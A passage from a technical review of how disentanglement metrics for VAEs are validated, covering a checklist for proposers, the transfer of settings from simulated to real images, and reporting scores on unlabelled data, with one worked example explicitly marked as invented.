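If a new metric has a correlation of 0.8 with an existing metric, and the existing metric has a correlation of 0.8 with true disentanglement, the new metric's correlation with true disentanglement can be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. LSSI has a correlation of 0.66 with the BetaVAE metric. If the BetaVAE metric's correlation with true disentanglement is also 0.8, LSSI's can be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.98. Even these ranges are optimistic, because nobody knows how strongly the existing metrics correlate with true disentanglement in trained models.

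Two metrics can also agree because they share a fault. In the 15-feature test, FactorVAE never had more than three informative dimensions for the four factors, so at least one factor was missing or shared a dimension. Yet its LSSI and BetaVAE scores were both too high. It came second on LSSI because $c_2$ measures the model against the number of dimensions it used, not the number of factors. It scored 0.99 on the BetaVAE metric, on which a model can get a perfect score even when one factor is missing.

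Agreement with other metrics is still worth reporting, because checking it can reveal programming errors and a metric that correlates with none of the others needs an explanation. But stronger evidence requires cases where the right score is known without consulting another metric.

### Checks for a proposer, in order

The cheap checks come first, because a metric that fails one of them isn't ready for thousands of trained models.

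1. Name the property that the metric measures, and state the score it should give when that property is perfect, partial or absent. Say what it ignores.
2. Work out the score by hand for a few tiny codes. Include a missing factor, two factors in one dimension, two copies of a factor, a rotation and an exclusive-or.
3. Make changes that shouldn't matter: reorder the dimensions, flip their signs, rescale them and add unused ones. LSSI fails the last of these.
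4. Run the hand-built tests, with the old metrics alongside. Zhang and Sugiyama's table, which puts every old and new score for each code in one row, is a good model.
5. Score a random code of the same size, and a plain autoencoder, to find out what a low score looks like.
6. Vary the metric's own settings, the sample size and the correlation between factors, and report how far the scores and the rankings move.
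7. Score trained models that other people made, on several data sets with known factors. The models that Locatello and colleagues released are suitable. Score each run separately, and include a set such as XYSquares, on which the standard VAEs fail.
8. Report the rank correlation with each old metric, the number of models and the number of ties. Repeat the calculation without the best and worst groups, since these can produce the whole correlation.
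9. Take the models on which the new and old metrics disagree most, and find out which is right by changing one factor at a time and recording which latent dimensions respond.
10. If the metric needs no labels, test it on data that push every run towards the same entangled code, such as the altered images of Zietlow and colleagues.
11. Choose a task that the metric should predict before seeing any results, and make sure that the task isn't the metric under another name.
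12. Publish the code, the thresholds and the separate parts of the score, so that others can repeat the calculation.

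## Using scores on real data

Supervised metrics can't score a model on unlabelled data, so people often rely on scores from labelled test sets. They can find the settings that score best on the test set and use those settings to train a new model on their own data, or they can apply the model trained on the test set directly to their data.

### Carrying settings to another data set

Locatello and colleagues tried the first approach with their benchmark models. A setting was one of 36 combinations of method and regularisation strength, and each trial had three steps:

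1. Pick a data set, a metric and a seed at random, and find the setting with the highest score.
2. Take a model with that setting but a newly drawn seed.
3. Compare it with a randomly chosen model, on the same data set and metric or on different ones.

The table gives the share of 10,000 trials in which the chosen setting scored at least as high as the random model:

| | Same data set | Different data set |
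|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different metric | 62.1% | 52.7% |

If the original score carried no information, the chosen setting would beat the random model half the time. Ties also count as successes. If both models have the same seed, they are the same model in one trial out of 36, which raises the baseline to about 51.4%. Choosing a setting by its MIG on dSprites in the hope of a high DCI score on Cars3D is therefore hardly better than choosing at random.

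Even the best figure is well below 100%, probably mainly because of the seed. If scores are roughly normal and the seed accounts for 41% of their variance, the setting that scores best out of 36, with one run each, should beat a random model about 83% of the time. With enough seeds to find the truly best setting, the figure would rise to about 91%.

Good settings carried over consistently only between dSprites and Color-dSprites, which contain the same shapes. Settings chosen using IRS generally transferred better, but IRS agrees poorly with the other metrics. Even with a good setting, the user still has to identify the best of several runs on the new data.

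### From simulation to photographs

Settings may carry over better if the labelled data imitate the target, as MPI3D's realistic and simplified renderings imitate its photographs. In *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, Gondal and colleagues trained the six standard methods on each of the three versions, with five regularisation strengths and three seeds, giving 270 models. They picked the setting that scored best in simulation on a randomly chosen metric, then compared it with a randomly chosen setting on the photographs, again using a randomly chosen metric.

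The chosen setting won 72% of the time with the realistic renderings and 78% with the simplified ones. Both results are well above the 50% baseline and the 52.7% for unrelated data sets, although that test differed in its details. With only three seeds per setting, the difference between 72% and 78% could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that crude simulations are better. The result does suggest that a crude simulation can be good enough for choosing settings.

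When models trained on simulated images were applied directly to the photographs, their MIG scores were clearly lower than those of models trained and scored on the same version of the dataset. Other metrics showed a similar pattern. In the reconstructions that Gondal and colleagues show, a model trained on simplified renderings failed completely on the photographs. One trained on realistic renderings nearly always got the background, arm position and camera height right, but often got the object wrong, probably because the object takes up few pixels.

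Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024), in *Transferring disentangled representations*, tested direct transfer to more varied photographs. They trained 20 models on each source set, using pairs of images that differed in one factor, and then encoded images from a target set. They trained classifiers to predict each target factor, first from the whole representation and then from the single dimension that encoded the factor best. These are some of the results, in percent:

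| Source and target | Accuracy, whole representation | Accuracy, one dimension | DCI disentanglement | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites to Color-dSprites | 68.1 | 57.8 | 42.9 | 34.0 |
| dSprites to Noisy-dSprites | 30.0 | 25.8 | 22.0 | 13.9 |
| Color-dSprites to photographs of objects on a turntable | 24.5 | 14.9 | 10.4 | 4.1 |
| Color-dSprites to photographs of household objects | 50.1 | 28.5 | 7.8 | 1.8 |

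Accuracies are not comparable between rows with different factors, but the fall in DCI and MIG is large. Background noise alone can cause much of this fall. Dapueto and colleagues conclude that explicitness usually survives the move to real images, while modularity and compactness decline. The average accuracy conceals a complete failure on the pose of the household objects, which the classifiers identified 0.3% of the time. Guessing among its 263 values would give about 0.4%. The source images contained no rotation in depth, so nothing in training required the models to represent it.

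Further training on the unlabeled target images usually improved accuracy. In the last row, it lowered DCI disentanglement from 7.8 to 5.5, although Dapueto and colleagues say that it never does harm.

Using pretrained features as input may help preserve disentanglement. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* compares models that take raw images as input with models that take features from DINO, a large pretrained vision network. After further training on a new data set, the models that used DINO features kept the disentanglement of the source model, while those that used raw images lost some of it. The learned representation had a MIG of 40%, compared with 3% for the DINO features.

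### Whether higher scores predict usefulness

Many users want a representation that makes some later task easier, rather than disentanglement for its own sake. The benchmark includes a simple test of this, in which Locatello and colleagues trained logistic regressions and boosted trees to predict the factors from each representation, using 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labelled examples.

On the dSprites variants, and to some degree on Shapes3D, models that scored higher on any metric except Modularity tended to predict more accurately. The relationship was weaker or absent on other datasets, such as Cars3D. It may have appeared because some metrics partly measure how much information the representation holds. An entangled representation with the same information might have done equally well.

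A common argument for disentanglement is that it reduces the number of labelled examples a later task needs. To test this, Locatello and colleagues divided the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio. The clearest exception was boosted trees on Shapes3D, where models with higher DCI disentanglement or MIG did better with few examples.

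However, the ratio can favor inaccurate models. A model that reaches 60% accuracy with 100 examples and 90% with 10,000 gets 0.67, while one that reaches only 20% with either number gets a perfect 1. Some AnnealedVAE models had high ratios on Scream-dSprites for this reason. The benchmark also contained few well-disentangled models, so better-disentangled ones might have shown a benefit.

Predicting factors one by one doesn't require them to be in separate dimensions. Locatello and colleagues expect larger benefits in tasks that depend on this separation, and cite two studies from 2019. Van Steenkiste and colleagues found that disentangled representations reduced the number of examples needed for abstract visual reasoning. Locatello and different co-authors showed that disentanglement can help isolate a sensitive attribute and so reduce its influence on a prediction, even if nobody has recorded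 the attribute.

The evidence from more general tasks is mixed. In *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021) created ten tasks for each of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D by feeding the true factors into randomly initialised neural networks and using the outputs as targets. They trained predictors on representations from plain autoencoders, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs. Whether disentanglement helped depended on the data set, and they call the result inconclusive.

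The same study found a clearer effect in the opposite direction. Networks trained on all ten tasks at once usually had higher disentanglement scores than untrained networks or networks trained on one task. Disentanglement and usefulness can therefore be correlated because training for many uses produces disentanglement, rather than because disentanglement makes a representation useful.

Results also conflict on whether disentangled models generalise beyond their training data. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020) used a million simulated images and over 1,800 labelled photographs of the same physical setup. It found that disentanglement was a good predictor of performance on later tasks with data unlike the training data. For models trained with weak supervision, the reconstruction loss, which requires no labels, was also good enough to choose models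 that generalised well.

*Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, 2024) describes disentangled models as extremely limited at handling new combinations of familiar properties, such as a known shape in a colour it never had during training. Models that represent each object separately did better. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes the relationship between disentanglement and this kind of generalisation as still unclear. It identifies interacting factors as the hard case, because a model can score high on disentanglement and still fail on new combinations of them.

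A metric computed on the same combinations of factor values as the training data can't show whether a model fails on new ones. Anyone who needs a model to handle new combinations should leave some out of training and test the model on those.

### Labels from vision-language models

Another approach is to label the real data and then compute a supervised metric. Barami and colleagues do this with a vision-language model. Their pipeline finds factors by comparing pairs of videos and drops rare factors.

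They compared its labels with human ones on 100 samples from VoxCeleb, a collection of videos of people talking:

| Factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| sex | 100% |
| background | 92% |
| hair colour | 84% |
| hair style | 81% |
| lighting | 72% |
| shirt colour | 63% |

With 100 samples, the hair colour figure is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. Barami and colleagues attribute the low accuracy for lighting and shirt colour to visual ambiguity, which also affects human judgement.

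Label errors lower the scores even when the representation is perfect. Suppose a factor has two equally common values, a latent dimension holds the true value exactly, and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. The dimension then carries only 0.53 bits of information about the label, so the factor's MIG can't exceed 0.53. With 16% wrong, the limit is 0.37. Scores based on such labels are therefore not comparable with scores based on true ones, and a low score for shirt colour may be due more to label errors than to the representation.

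Random label errors affect every model similarly, so they may leave the ranking intact. Barami and colleagues checked this on two artificial datasets with known factors, the video version of Shapes3D and a set of animated game characters. They ranked methods by the average of the three DCI scores and a metric that swaps factors between videos. The rankings with generated labels and with true labels were almost identical. This is encouraging, but the benchmark has only six methods, and simple artificial figures are easier to label than real people.

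Systematic errors are a bigger problem. If a vision-language model often calls a white shirt grey in dim light, its labels for shirt colour depend partly on lighting. A representation that correctly separates shirt colour from lighting would then look entangled, and one that mixes them as the labels do could score higher. Someone could detect this by using the 100 human labels to check whether the model's errors in one factor depend on the value of another.

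Better labels also don't fix weak models. When Barami and colleagues trained their best method on VoxCeleb, the reconstructions were blurry, and changing a person's apparent sex also changed the background.

### Measured quantities as factors

Some real data come with measurements that can stand in for factors. Yang, Li and colleagues (*GDLAM*, 2026) trained a model on videos of robots and people handling objects. The model infers a latent vector that describes what changed between two consecutive frames and is divided into four groups of dimensions. The researchers scored the model using seven recorded components of the robot's action, six for the movement of the end of the arm and one for the gripper. They call these scores label-free because training doesn't use the recorded actions, but computing the scores does, so the metrics are supervised.

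On 5,000 pairs of frames that the model had not seen in training, it scored well above the best earlier model, MVP-LAM:

| Metric | GDLAM | MVP-LAM |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| MIG | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The Modularity scores are not a fair comparison, because Yang and colleagues pooled the information in each group before applying the formula. MVP-LAM has no groups, so they treated its whole vector as one group. If that vector were equally informative about all seven components, it would score 0, even if each of its dimensions held only one component. Four groups that split the same components among them in any way would score 0.875, as long as each group held at least one. Some of the gap therefore comes from the difference in the number of groups.

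The recorded actions also leave out lighting, the objects and the movement of anything the robot doesn't touch, so the scores can show whether the representation separates the components of the robot's movement, but not whether it separates everything else in the video. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their groups may not match concepts a person would recognise.

They also tested the new representation's usefulness directly, by pretraining robot controllers with it. The controllers succeeded in 66.7% of attempts on one simulated benchmark, 9.4 percentage points more than with MVP-LAM, and in 94.4% on another. This is stronger evidence of practical value than a disentanglement score, but it doesn't show that disentanglement caused the improvement, because the new model also retained more information about the actions. When the researchers removed parts of the model one at a time, they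 reported the effect on DCI and on information but not on the controllers' success.

Scores support even fewer conclusions when only one factor is measured. A metric can then measure compactness and explicitness, but not modularity, which requires at least two factors that a dimension could mix. In *Latent Verse*, Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues (2026) checked their tools on simulated data, then analysed representations of electrical recordings and scans of the heart from UK Biobank, a large medical database. They used the PQ interval, a delay between two stages of a heartbeat, as a factor. The representation of the electrical recordings concentrated information about this interval in fewer dimensions than the representation of the scans did, which is unsurprising because doctors measure the interval from electrical recordings.

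Measurements can also serve as training targets. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (2026) scores each part of a representation by how much better it predicts its intended measures of a person's performance than it predicts the others. Training an autoencoder on these measures was not enough to separate the skills as well as the proposed method did.

When suitable measurements don't exist, researchers may simulate them. In *Structural Equation–VAE*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a model for survey-like tables in which groups of questions each reflect one hidden trait. They tested it on simulated tables of 50,000 rows, with 4 to 12 traits and six questions per trait. For realism, they let 15% of the questions depend on a second trait and added a disturbance that affected every answer. But they gave the model the correct grouping of questions. Its high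 scores show that it works when the theory behind the grouping is right, but they can't show whether that theory is right for a real survey.

### A reporting example for unlabelled photographs

Suppose a laboratory has 40,000 unlabelled photographs of single leaves and wants to know whether β-TCVAE separates the leaves' properties better than a plain VAE. A program can measure each leaf's area, length-to-width ratio, and brightness, and a vision-language model can label whether the leaf is damaged. If a person checks 200 of these labels and finds that about 90% are right, the sample gives the labels' accuracy to within about four percentage points.

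The researchers choose β on simulated leaves, with several seeds for each value, before they compute any scores on the photographs. They then train ten seeds of each model on the photographs. To compute DCI, they fit the trees on 1,000 images and test them on 500. This exceeds the minimum of roughly 500 samples that Joshi and colleagues found for DCI and $R^2$.

The comparison needs two baselines besides the plain VAE. Shuffling the latent vectors between images shows how a meaningless representation would score. Training a network to predict the four properties directly from the images shows what the labels alone could achieve. Locatello and colleagues argue that anyone who uses labels to choose an unsupervised model should also compare it with methods that train on labels.

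The following results are invented. They give the average over ten seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Score | Plain VAE | β-TCVAE | β-TCVAE, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCI disentanglement, four properties | 0.31 (0.10) | 0.46 (0.10) | 0.05 (0.02) |
| $R^2$, three measured properties | 0.80 (0.03) | 0.79 (0.03) | 0.00 (0.01) |
| UDR | 0.40 (0.08) | 0.62 (0.08) | not computed |
| Accuracy at detecting a disease, trained on 200 expert labels | 71% (2) | 72% (2) | 50% (2) |

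The gap in DCI disentanglement is 0.15, and two standard errors of the difference are about 0.09, so the seeds are unlikely to explain it. The gaps in $R^2$ and disease detection are smaller than two standard errors. This calculation doesn't work for UDR, because each run's score depends on the other runs. The write-up could say:

On these photographs, β-TCVAE separated area, shape, brightness and damage better than a plain VAE with the same architecture. Both models held about the same amount of linearly readable information about the three measured properties. We found no evidence that β-TCVAE helps detect disease. The β-TCVAE runs were more alike than the plain VAE runs.

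The laboratory should also publish the score of every run, the results for each property and the correlations between properties. If larger leaves tend to be brighter, it should also score area and brightness as a separate pair.

The scores cover only the four properties that the laboratory chose. They don't show whether β-TCVAE separates others, such as species or vein pattern, so they don't justify saying that it has learned the factors behind the photographs. The higher UDR doesn't justify this either, because all ten runs could have learned the same entangled representation. To make a claim about leaves photographed with another camera, the laboratory would have to score the models on those photographs too.
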